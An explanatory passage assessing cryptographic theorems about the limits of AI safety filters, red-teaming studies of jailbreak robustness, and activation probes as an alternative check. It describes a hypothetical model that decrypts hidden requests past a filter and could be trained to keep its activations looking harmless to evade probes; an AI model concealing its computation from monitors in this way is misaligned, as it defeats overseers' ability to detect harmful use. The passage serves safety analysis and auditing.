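Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) reports that the results "should always hold for any filter-based alignment system". This is too strong for the theorems as stated, which show that for every fast filter, there is some model it can't make safe. They don't show that every filtered model has such a hole, or that an attacker could find it.

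A filter can also be useful without offering a guarantee. Cunningham and colleagues warn that no defence is perfectly robust, but red-teamers rarely got past their final system. Timm and colleagues found that the cost of breaking leading models varied more than a hundredfold, and they link the best results to more than a year of work on layered safeguards. Their test left out attacks that adapt to a model's responses, so it is better evidence of how models withstand someone trying known techniques than of how they withstand a determined expert.

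In the conference version, Ball and colleagues conclude that companies must spend at least as much on safety as on capability, which goes well beyond what they prove. The theorem compares how long a filter and a model run on a prompt, not how much money a company spends on each. A company could spend heavily on training a filter that still runs too briefly to solve the puzzle. The theorems also don't show that a filter with as much computing power as the model would succeed.

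The theorems also don't cover checks inside the model. To answer a hidden request, M′ has to decrypt it, so the decrypted request exists somewhere in its computation even though it never reaches the filter. A probe that reads the model's activations might detect it there without solving the puzzle. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) makes a similar point about ordinary filters. It considers them the best option for someone who can't see inside the model, but notes that they miss everything that happens there.

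But nobody has proved that probes would catch M′, and Kramár and colleagues' difficulty with long inputs shows that probes have weaknesses too. A developer who built M′ on purpose might also train it to keep its activations looking harmless, so an outside auditor would need to inspect the model itself rather than rely only on the developer's probe. Ball and colleagues recommend giving government auditors access to a model's internals, including its weights.
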